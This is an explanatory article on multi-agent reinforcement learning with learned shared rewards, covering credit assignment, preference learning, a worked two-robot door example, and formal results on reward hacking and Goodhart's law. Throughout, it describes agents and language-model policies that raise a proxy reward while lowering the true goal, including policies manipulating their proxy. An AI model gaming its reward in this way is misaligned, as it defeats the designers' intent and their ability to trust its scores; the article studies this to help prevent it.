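# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with a shared learned reward: how a team can score well and miss the intended goal

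## How a team of agents is trained on a reward learned from people

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents (programs or robots that choose actions) learn by trial and error in one environment. The agents receive a numerical reward after each step or at the end of an episode, and a learning algorithm adjusts their behaviour to increase the total reward. In cooperative settings, every agent receives the same reward. Cooperative teams include fleets of warehouse robots, a city's traffic signals, and groups of language models working on one task.

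In a board game, the rules supply the reward. But a designer who wants "fluid teamwork", an example from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), has no formula for it. Designers therefore often fit a reward function, called a learned reward, to evidence of what people want: demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts, or the scores of a model that grades the work. The true reward measures what the designers or demonstrators wanted. In experiments, it is usually a known score that the researchers withhold from training. Any reward the team trains on in its place is a proxy reward, whether learned or written by hand. A team that trains hard on a proxy can raise its proxy score while doing worse on the true reward.

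### The cooperative Markov game

The usual model of such a team is the cooperative Markov game. It has $n$ agents and a set of states, where a state $s$ fully describes the environment at one moment. At each step, every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$ from its own set, and the tuple $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the whole team one number, the shared reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) calls this model a multi-agent Markov decision process, while the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) treats it as the common-reward case of a stochastic game.

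A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the joint policy $\pi$ is the rule that produces the joint action, made up of one policy for each agent. The team's task is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A common reward makes it easy to define a solution, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, though finding one may be hard. Joint actions multiply quickly: with six actions per agent, three agents have 216 joint actions and five agents have 7,776.

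In many applications no agent knows the whole state. For example, a robot at one end of a warehouse cannot see the shelf that another robot has just emptied. The partially observed form of the game, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), adds a set of observations for each agent and a probability for each observation, given the joint action and the new state. Agent $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its own history of actions and observations. The probability of a joint action is the product of these terms. According to Amato, the worst-case complexity of finding an optimal solution is polynomial in the size of the system for an ordinary Markov decision process, but essentially doubly exponential for a Dec-POMDP.

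Practitioners ease the difficulty by training the agents centrally and running them separately. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has access to the joint action, every agent's observations and sometimes the state itself. Afterwards, each agent acts using only its own history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative problems. Amato agrees that it is the most common, but adds that agents that learn separately from the start sometimes do as well or better. The learned reward is needed only during training, and by the time the agents are put to work, any error in it has already affected their policies.

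### Dividing one reward among many agents

A shared reward measures how well the team did but not how much each agent contributed. Credit assignment is the rule that decides how much of the shared reward each agent receives in training. If a two-player football team receives 1 for a goal, giving all the credit to either player or half to each adds up to the same reward. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams whose agents act in a fixed order, therefore calls credit assignment underdetermined, both in classical teams and in teams of language models. The simplest rule gives every agent the full reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) observes that training then updates all the agents as if they had contributed equally, even when one contributed most. It proposes comparing the outcome with and without each agent.

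*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems that can arise in training. An agent may receive spurious rewards for things its teammates did out of its sight, and so learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. An agent may also become "lazy". In the paper's example, one player on a football team has become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots turn out worse for the team on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

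Their remedy is value decomposition. The algorithm estimates the return $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ that the team can expect if it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ after the joint history $\mathbf{h}$, and it builds this estimate as a sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Each term depends only on one agent's history and action. During training, the algorithm adds up the terms and compares the total with a target, which is the reward the team has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It then adjusts all the terms together to bring the total closer to the target. No agent receives its own reward; the algorithm infers each agent's share by fitting the total. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term, and because the total is a sum, these separate choices also maximise the total. Five agents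 with six actions each compare 30 values at each step, while a central controller would have to compare 7,776. The decomposition is exact in the simple case where the reward is itself a sum of parts, each depending on only one agent.

It fits badly when the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) imagine furniture-assembling robots, two of which must lift a tabletop together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the team earns 10 if both robots lift, 4 if both sort screws instead, and −5 if one lifts alone and the tabletop tips over.

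| | Robot B lifts | Robot B sorts screws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A lifts | 10 | −5 |
| Robot A sorts screws | −5 | 4 |

When each entry in a two-by-two table is the sum of one value per agent, the two diagonals have the same total. Here the totals are 14 and −10, so no per-agent values can reproduce the table. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes QMIX, a later method that replaces the sum with a more flexible function that never falls when a per-agent value rises. This covers more games, but Amato notes that it too should fail when agents' choices depend on each other within a step. A poor fit is sometimes harmless, because each agent's highest value may still belong to the right action.

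### Where the learned reward comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations of the task by people or expert agents. An algorithm searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour earns a high return compared with the alternatives, and the team then trains on that function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several weaknesses: demonstrations generally do not determine a unique reward, good demonstrations have to exist, agents trained this way struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like a machine to adopt. As an extreme example of the first weakness, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrators'.

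In preference learning people only have to compare. A person looks at two recordings of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and picks the better one. The standard link between such choices and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)},$$

where the left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers $\tau_1$, and $R(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the learned rewards along a recording. Equal returns give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95. The algorithm adjusts the reward function until the choices that people made are as probable as possible. Because the weaker recording always keeps some chance of winning, the model can absorb a certain amount of human error. Kaufmann and colleagues add a warning: the fit makes the function good at comparing recordings, but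 its job afterwards is to train agents, and the mismatch can lead to poor policies.

Training a team also requires deciding what people should compare. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) pairs joint trajectories, one from the current agents and the other from a comparator such as an earlier version of them. Mu and colleagues object that people are bad at judging a whole team. In a multiplayer battle game, for example, they would have to assess attackers, defenders and supporters at once. Mu and colleagues instead assign a separate expert to each agent, fit a Bradley-Terry reward for each, and add the results into one shared reward. Each comparison is easier, but the method assumes that an expert can tell how much one agent's conduct helped the team, so the experts have to solve the credit-assignment problem. Mu and colleagues also allow automated scripts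 to serve as experts.

The reward can also come from a judge, a model whose score of the team's output serves as the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats people as the only source of truth about the goal, and using a judge makes their influence on the reward less direct. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the target of such training as another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. Judges can score more outputs than people can, but they usually score the system as a whole, which leaves the problem of assigning credit to each agent. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) takes a success score or rubric score for a group of language models and divides it among them according to Shapley value, the average improvement an agent brings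 across the possible sub-teams. If the total score is wrong, this division does not correct it, because the shares still add up to the same total. Verifiers, such as unit tests or checkers of mathematical answers, are outcome-based and not learned. Wang and colleagues still count them as proxies because they reward the final answer and ignore the steps that led to it.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

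According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimises it hard. In a hypothetical example from Su and colleagues, an engineer spends weeks tuning a reward for furniture robots. The reward includes points for picking up a screw, and the robots repeatedly pick up and drop the same one. Picking up screws was a fair sign of progress as long as nobody was trying to maximise it. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward or leaving it low. Researchers also have formal results on which proxies a policy can hack at all.

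The engineer in that story wrote the reward by hand. A learned reward can fail in the same way, and the data it was learned from can be a further cause. Wang and colleagues write that high scores go together with good work early in training, but that strong optimisation then drives the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Researchers had turned to human feedback partly to fix badly written rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues still consider it a promising solution because feedback is often closer to the true objective than a manual formula is. They also report that its effectiveness is disputed, because agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement or to steer people towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

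### Reward error, coordination failure and training failure

A team can have a poor true score without having hacked the reward. In a reward error, the proxy gives some other joint policy a higher score than the one people wanted, and a team that optimises well will find that policy. The robots with the screw are an example.

In a coordination failure, the agents settle on an inferior joint policy even though the reward is right. Suppose the numbers in the tabletop example are exactly what the designers want. If each robot currently sorts screws nine times in ten, its partner earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 by lifting and 3.1 by sorting. Each robot therefore learns to sort more often, and the team ends up with 4 when it could have had 10. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the result by changing its behaviour while all the others keep to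 theirs. Albrecht and colleagues name the choice among several equilibria as one of the main challenges of the field. Mu and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that their method leads to a Nash equilibrium, but this guarantee doesn't rule out an inferior one, such as both robots always sorting screws.

In a training failure, the learning process itself breaks down. The lazy football player and spurious rewards are both examples. Each agent's environment also changes as its teammates learn, and Albrecht and colleagues describe cycles in which every agent keeps adapting to policies that have already changed. Training can fail even on small problems. Sunehag and colleagues recall a 1998 result in which two independent learners failed on a game with three actions each and no states. Training failure is hard to separate from coordination failure, since a better algorithm or more exploration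 might fix either.

A failure is reward hacking only if the team exploits an error in the reward. In principle, hacking differs from the other failures in its scores, because a team that hacks has a high proxy reward, while poor coordination and unstable learning lower the proxy reward as well as the true one. In practice, results for teams often mix these failures. A typical experiment finds that agents with a learned reward reach a lower true score than some reference, and the shortfall may come from a slightly wrong reward, poor coordination and unstable learning all at once. Mu and colleagues compare their agents with an "oracle" team that trains on the true reward, which helps separate the causes if both teams use the same algorithm. Even then, a learned reward may rank every joint policy correctly but be so noisy that the agents learn poorly from it. The shortfall is then a training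 failure, even though only the reward differs between the teams.

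## A two-robot example, and the general reasons a learned reward fails under optimisation

A reward that fits its data perfectly can still lead a team to the worst behaviour available, as in the following constructed game. Two robots, A and B, take boxes through a spring-loaded door. On each attempt, each robot chooses to carry a box (C) or hold the door (H) without knowing what the other will choose. If one carries and the other holds, a box gets through and the true reward is 10. If both hold, nothing moves and the true reward is 0. If both carry, the door swings shut on them and the true reward is −10.

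The designers fit a reward to a record of scored attempts. Every score in it is correct, and the record includes every pair of actions except both carrying, which nobody who knew the door ever tried. The designers choose a simple form, one term for each robot:

$$\hat R(a_A, a_B) = r_A(a_A) + r_B(a_B).$$

With 10 for carrying and 0 for holding, this matches the whole record.

| Joint action | In the data | True reward | Learned reward |
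|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | yes | 0 | 0 |
| A carries, B holds | yes | 10 | 10 |
| A holds, B carries | yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both carry | no | −10 | 20 |

The 20 doesn't depend on how the designers fitted the reward. As in the tabletop example, the reward adds one value per robot, so the two mixed pairs must have the same total as the two matching pairs. Both carrying must therefore get 10 + 10 − 0 = 20. More records of the same three pairs wouldn't change this.

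### Training the robots on the fitted reward

Suppose that both robots run the same program and that each carries with probability $p$, independently of the other. Exactly one of them carries with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both carry with probability $p^2$. The expected rewards are

$$\text{proxy} = 20p, \qquad \text{true} = 10 \cdot 2p(1-p) - 10p^2 = 20p - 30p^2.$$

The proxy rises at the same rate whatever the value of $p$, so training on it pushes $p$ all the way to 1.

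| $p$ | Attempts in which both carry | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 11% | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 44% | 13.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | −10 |

This is a Goodhart curve, in which the true reward rises until $p = 1/3$ and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. The true reward improves at first because the robots seldom both carry. This happens only once in a hundred attempts at $p = 0.1$, where a robot that carries nearly always finds its teammate at the door. A designer who checked the true reward only at that stage would conclude that the learned reward works.

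Someone who watched only one robot at the end of training would not notice anything odd, because each robot sometimes carries in the data. Only the combination of both robots carrying is new.

### Copying each demonstrator separately

The row for $p = 1/2$ also describes a team with no learned reward. Suppose one demonstrator carries while the other holds in half of the attempts, and they swap roles in the other half. They earn 10 on every attempt. If each robot is trained to copy a different demonstrator, each correctly learns to carry half the time. But the robots choose independently, so they both carry in a quarter of attempts and both hold in another quarter, and the team earns 2.5 on average. Copying the demonstrators separately loses the link between their choices. A signal that both robots can observe, such as whose turn it is to carry, would restore it.

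A similar problem arises when designers try to keep a team close to its demonstrators. They often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain the main purpose of this penalty in language-model training: the policy should stay near the behaviour on which the reward model was trained, where its errors are hopefully small. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

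$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the new behaviour and $Q$ the reference. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when $P$ includes something that $Q$ never does.

For a team, the designers have to decide whether $x$ is one robot's action or the joint action. Suppose both robots always carry. If $x$ is one robot's action, each robot has a divergence of $\ln 2$ from a demonstrator who carries half the time, and the sum over both robots is $2 \ln 2$, about 1.39. If $x$ is the joint action, the divergence is infinite, because the demonstrators never both carry.

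| Behaviour | Divergence summed over robots | Divergence of joint actions | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot copies one demonstrator | 0 | infinite | 2.5 |
| A always carries, B always holds | 1.39 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Both always carry | 1.39 | infinite | −10 |

The per-robot measure gives the best and worst joint policies the same distance, so a penalty based on it cannot lead the team to a true reward of 10. If the robots maximise the learned reward minus $\beta$ times their summed divergence, each carries with probability $1/(1 + e^{-10/\beta})$, which is above one half for every positive $\beta$. A very strong penalty brings the true reward up towards 2.5, and a weaker one leaves it lower. The infinite values arise only when the demonstrators never slip. If the demonstrators both carried in 1 per cent of attempts and both held in another 1 per cent, the joint divergence of always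 carrying would be $\ln 100$, about 4.6, while the per-robot sum would still be 1.39.

### Repairing the reward

The additive form has no way to express that carrying is good only while the other robot holds the door. An interaction term supplies it. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be 1 when the robot carries and 0 when it holds, and fit

$$\hat R = 10c_A + 10c_B + w\,c_A c_B.$$

In the original record the product $c_A c_B$ is always zero, so every value of $w$ fits equally well, and a fitting method that prefers small coefficients would leave $w$ at zero. Adding a single observed failure gives $20 + w = -10$, so $w = -30$, and the learned reward is then right for all four pairs.

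The observation alone would not have been enough if the designers had kept the additive form. With equal weight on all four pairs, the least-squares fit is 7.5 for both holding, 2.5 for each mixed pair and −2.5 for both carrying. Both holding has the highest reward, so a team that trains on it stands at the door forever.

A correct reward also doesn't guarantee that the robots will do the task well. At $p = 1/3$, a robot earns 3.33 on average whether it carries or holds, so neither gains by changing on its own, and two robots that share one program stay there. This is the kind of coordination failure described in the previous section. With separate programs, the balance is unstable. Once one robot carries slightly more often than the other, its partner does better by holding, and their roles diverge until the team earns 10.

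### Unhackable proxies

The example raises the question of whether some proxies are safe to optimise however a team goes about it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal answer for single agents. Take an environment, a set of policies and two reward functions with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

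$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise it is unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that have different true rewards. The robots' additive reward is hackable, because going from $p = 1/3$ to $p = 1$ raises the proxy from 6.67 to 20 and lowers the true reward from 3.33 to −10.

The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to policy sets that contain an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy together with every policy obtained by sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, if the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial, they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same return. The set of all stationary policies,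 whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that the same is true of the set of policies that score close to the proxy's maximum and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so restricting the policies in either way does not avoid the result.

The reason is easiest to see if the agent may toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. By tossing a coin between these two policies and changing the odds, the agent can reach any return between the extremes. Suppose the odds that match a third policy's return under the proxy differ from the odds that match it under the true reward. A coin with odds between these values is then better than the third policy under one reward and worse under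 the other, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, the same odds must therefore match each policy's return under both rewards, which means that both rewards rank the policies identically. Stationary policies need a more technical argument, because mixing their action probabilities at every step is different from tossing one coin at the start.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a finite set contains at least two policies that visit states and actions with different frequencies, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward that is not equivalent to it. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores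 cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more.

In the example of the two robots at the door, consider a proxy reward that is 1 when exactly one robot carries and 0 otherwise. This proxy is unhackable if each robot sticks to one action, although it doesn't distinguish both holding from both carrying. It becomes hackable if the robots can randomise. If each carries 90 per cent of the time, the expected proxy reward is 0.18, higher than the 0 for both holding, but the expected true reward is −6.3.

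A team run by one central controller that sees the full state is, mathematically, a single agent whose action is the joint action, so the theorem still applies. A central controller of the two robots can set three probabilities freely, since the probabilities of the four joint actions must add up to one. Independent robots have only two, $p$ for robot A and $q$ for robot B, so their joint policies form a surface inside the solid of all joint policies. The theorem does not apply to this surface because it has no volume. Skalse and colleagues leave open which such sets admit an unhackable pair, but give one example that does and another that does not.

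A direct calculation for the two robots gives the same conclusion as the theorem. Every reward on the four joint actions has an expected value of the form $a + bp + cq + dpq$. If two such functions rise fastest in different directions at some point, some small change in $p$ and $q$ raises one while lowering the other. Their directions match everywhere only if one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, in which case they are equivalent. Independence therefore creates no safe proxies in this game. The calculation covers only one step with two actions per robot, not longer tasks in which agents see different things.

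The definition is deliberately strict. A pair counts as hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever find the offending policies, or if the proxy's only fault is to give a low score to something excellent. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable pair therefore won't necessarily lead to hacking in practice. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

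### The geometry of a Goodhart curve

Hackability leaves open when a decline will actually occur during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric account, again for single agents. It rests on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits counting for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

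The expected return is linear in these frequencies. Each policy is a point with the frequencies as its coordinates. Together the points fill a convex solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and optimisation moves the point as far as possible in that direction.

From the interior, steepest ascent on the proxy follows a straight line. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward is certain to rise along this line. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, where the policy has stopped taking some action in some state. The path then has to turn and follow the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and this new direction may lower the true reward. Under stronger optimisation, the path can hit more faces and the proxy gains less from each unit of movement,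 which makes a fall in the true reward more likely. The risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

To measure how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, random environments and tree-shaped ones. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent. They used value iteration, a planning method that works from a known model of the environment, so poor exploration or unstable learning cannot explain the drops. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards. The proxies were not fitted to human data, and each environment had only one agent.

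The guarantee of an initial rise in true reward does not hold in the door game. Once each reward's average over the four joint actions is subtracted, which does not affect the ranking of policies, the angle between the true and the additive reward is about 115 degrees. A central controller that starts with both robots holding and follows steepest ascent moves probability directly from both holding to both carrying, and the true reward falls steadily from 0 to −10. The early rise of the Goodhart curve appears in this game only when the robots act independently, because as they start to carry more often, they pass through attempts in which only one carries.

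Independence also changes the shape of the solid. The demonstrators' habit of taking turns is worth 10 and lies halfway between "A carries, B holds" and its reverse. A central controller can reach that midpoint, but independent robots that each carry half the time get 2.5. The points independent robots can reach form a curved surface, so the argument about straight paths and flat faces no longer applies, even though return is still linear in the occupancy measure.

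The geometry also leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. They should stop as soon as the next improvement satisfies

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert,$$

where $R_1$ is the proxy and $M R_1$ is the part of it that affects the ranking of policies. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. Once it is this small, some true reward consistent with $\theta$ would get worse. In the experiments the rule prevented every Goodhart drop, at a considerable price: the agents gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If $\theta$ is too small, the rule may offer no protection. The designers at the door, whose reward matches every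 record they have, would have little reason to allow for 115 degrees. In larger teams the occupancy measure also becomes hard to compute, as it needs an entry for every joint action in every state.

### Low error and high regret

A small error on the training data is weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise. Karwowski and colleagues point out that training a policy against a learned reward changes the data distribution, so a reward that is accurate on its training data may still fail to produce the desired behaviour. Regret measures this failure as the difference between the true reward of the best policy and that of the team's final policy.

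The robots' additive reward is wrong by 30 when both carry and right otherwise. Suppose the designers test it on new attempts in which both robots carry one time in a thousand. The average error is then 0.03. The trained team earns −10 where 10 was possible, so the regret is 20. If both robots carry only once in a million test attempts, the average error falls to 0.00003, but the regret is still 20.

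Data that contain every joint action give some protection. In a one-step task, suppose each joint action makes up at least a share $m$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$. The errors on the best joint action and on the one the team picks then add up to at most $\varepsilon/m$, so the regret is also at most $\varepsilon/m$. With a single agent and six equally frequent actions, an average error of 0.01 limits the regret to 0.06. With five such agents and 7,776 equally frequent joint actions, the same average error allows a regret of about 78. This is a worst-case bound, and a reward whose form suits the task may generalise far better. For longer tasks, theorems about learning from preferences specify which joint behaviour the data must cover.

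### Heavy-tailed error

The harm also depends on how large the rare errors can be. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. In their analysis, whether a KL penalty keeps optimisation safe depends on the tail of the error distribution. Extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

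Their argument is easy to follow with numbers. Let a new policy behave exactly like the reference, except that with probability $10/t$ it produces an output whose proxy reward exceeds $t$. This adds about 10 to the average proxy reward. When the output is rare under the reference, with probability $q$, the cost in divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\ln\frac{10/t}{q}.$$

If $q$ shrinks like $1/t^2$ (a heavy tail), the divergence is below 0.1 at $t = 1{,}000$ and below 0.0002 at a million. If $q$ shrinks like $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near 10. Under heavy-tailed error, a policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence from the reference, while its true reward is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has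 no upper limit, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty is relaxed.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models for language models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of randomly drawn or model-generated text looked mostly light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high reward found little to exploit. Using the best such text 1 per cent of the time would have required over 13 units of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the independence assumption is shakier, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward errors probably violate it.

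El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar result without a learning algorithm. They keep only the candidates whose measured score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. When the goal and the error are normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising, although the goal's correlation with the measure slowly fades. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises, then falls back to its level without selection. These results also assume that the goal and the error are independent, except for a worst case in which the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest and stronger selection makes the goal infinitely bad.

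Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two settings without assuming that goal and error are independent. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then still grows without limit as the score rises. In the second, the goal is light-tailed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for a score above $m$ then drives the expected goal to zero in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter error tail. A lighter error tail therefore makes the expected goal fall faster in this setting. Predicting the effect of optimisation requires knowing how the error depends on the goal, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

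In the door example, the whole error falls on the worst joint action, so the error and the true reward are far from independent. The rewards are also bounded. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart as they define it, but the regret here is still 20.

The selection results carry over directly to teams, since the candidates can be joint policies. The KL argument changes when agents act independently. Suppose the extreme score requires two agents to take a rare action at the same moment. A central controller can arrange this in exactly 1 per cent of cases. To match that rate, independent agents must each take the action 10 per cent of the time, and in 18 per cent of cases only one of them does. If the reference agents are also independent and very rarely take the action, the divergence is roughly ten times as large as with a central controller. With a power-law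 tail, the divergence still goes to zero as the scores grow, but more slowly.

### Variants of Goodhart's law in a team

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can separate a measure from its goal. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise, because choosing the highest score also tends to select for errors that raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Teams are more exposed to this problem because a team has more joint actions to choose from than a single agent has actions. If each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 1.3 among six scores and about 3.8 among 7,776.

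Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into regime change and model insufficiency. In regime change, the relationship is different in the new region. In model insufficiency, the fitted model was too simple, and the terms it left out were small in the data but matter after optimisation. The door game is a case of model insufficiency in which the missing term was exactly zero throughout the data. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes so sharply.

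In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but acting on the measure does not preserve the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. A reward for the robots could fail in the same way if it counted the minutes the door stands open, because the two robots would get the highest reward by both holding the door.

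Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. Teammates with one shared reward have the same goal, but it can differ from their designers' goal. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in this category, named after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In one type of cobra effect, the designer uses the measure as an incentive, and the agents cause an extremal failure by trying to raise it. This describes the robots well and requires no intent to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, which it treats as unlikely for the models it tested in 2022.

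*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the list to several interacting agents. Three of its five failure modes require an opponent who exploits a victim's model, feeds the victim false or filtered evidence, or takes over the victim's reward or outputs. These three do not arise among agents that share a reward, although an outsider could still inflict them on the team. The other two, accidental steering and coordination failure, can occur without a hostile agent.

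In accidental steering, several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, causing a failure that this agent did not or could not trigger alone. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent $i$ raises its own variable $x_i$. The common goal grows with the sum of the variables up to a threshold $T$ and collapses beyond it. Although the agents are collaborating, none can tell when to stop because none can see the others' variables. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions, each watching its local catch while the total approaches the point of collapse. The door example has the same structure, with a threshold of one carrier. Either robot can carry all the time without harm as long as the other holds the door. A shared reward would help if it reflected the threshold, but the additive reward keeps increasing past it.

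Coordination failure means that agents get in each other's way despite compatible goals. In Manheim's version with identical reward functions, agents spend part of their budgets competing for a resource that they all want used well, which leaves them less to spend on using it. As with the tabletop robots, a more accurate reward would not fix this. Manheim argues that satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough option instead of the best one, can help against accidental over-optimisation but is not an effective defence against system-wide failures that arise from the agents' interaction. His models illustrate such failures, but he provides no experiments showing how often they occur in trained teams.

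## Inferring a team's reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations usually come without scores. The designers of the door-carrying robots had a true reward for every recorded attempt, but a recording of people at work only shows what they did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrated actions, so it needs an assumption about how those actions depend on the reward. For a single demonstrator, researchers usually assume that actions with a higher expected return are more likely. This assumption is harder to state for a team, because the return from one member's action depends on what the others do.

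### Rational behaviour in a team

In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) replaced the single agent's optimal policy with an equilibrium among the demonstrators. The most common choice is the Nash equilibrium, but it assumes that nobody ever takes an inferior action, and real demonstrators make mistakes. The quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics, allows for mistakes but makes better actions more likely. It is defined by conditions that all the policies must satisfy at once, and these give no direct formula for how probable a demonstration is under a candidate reward.

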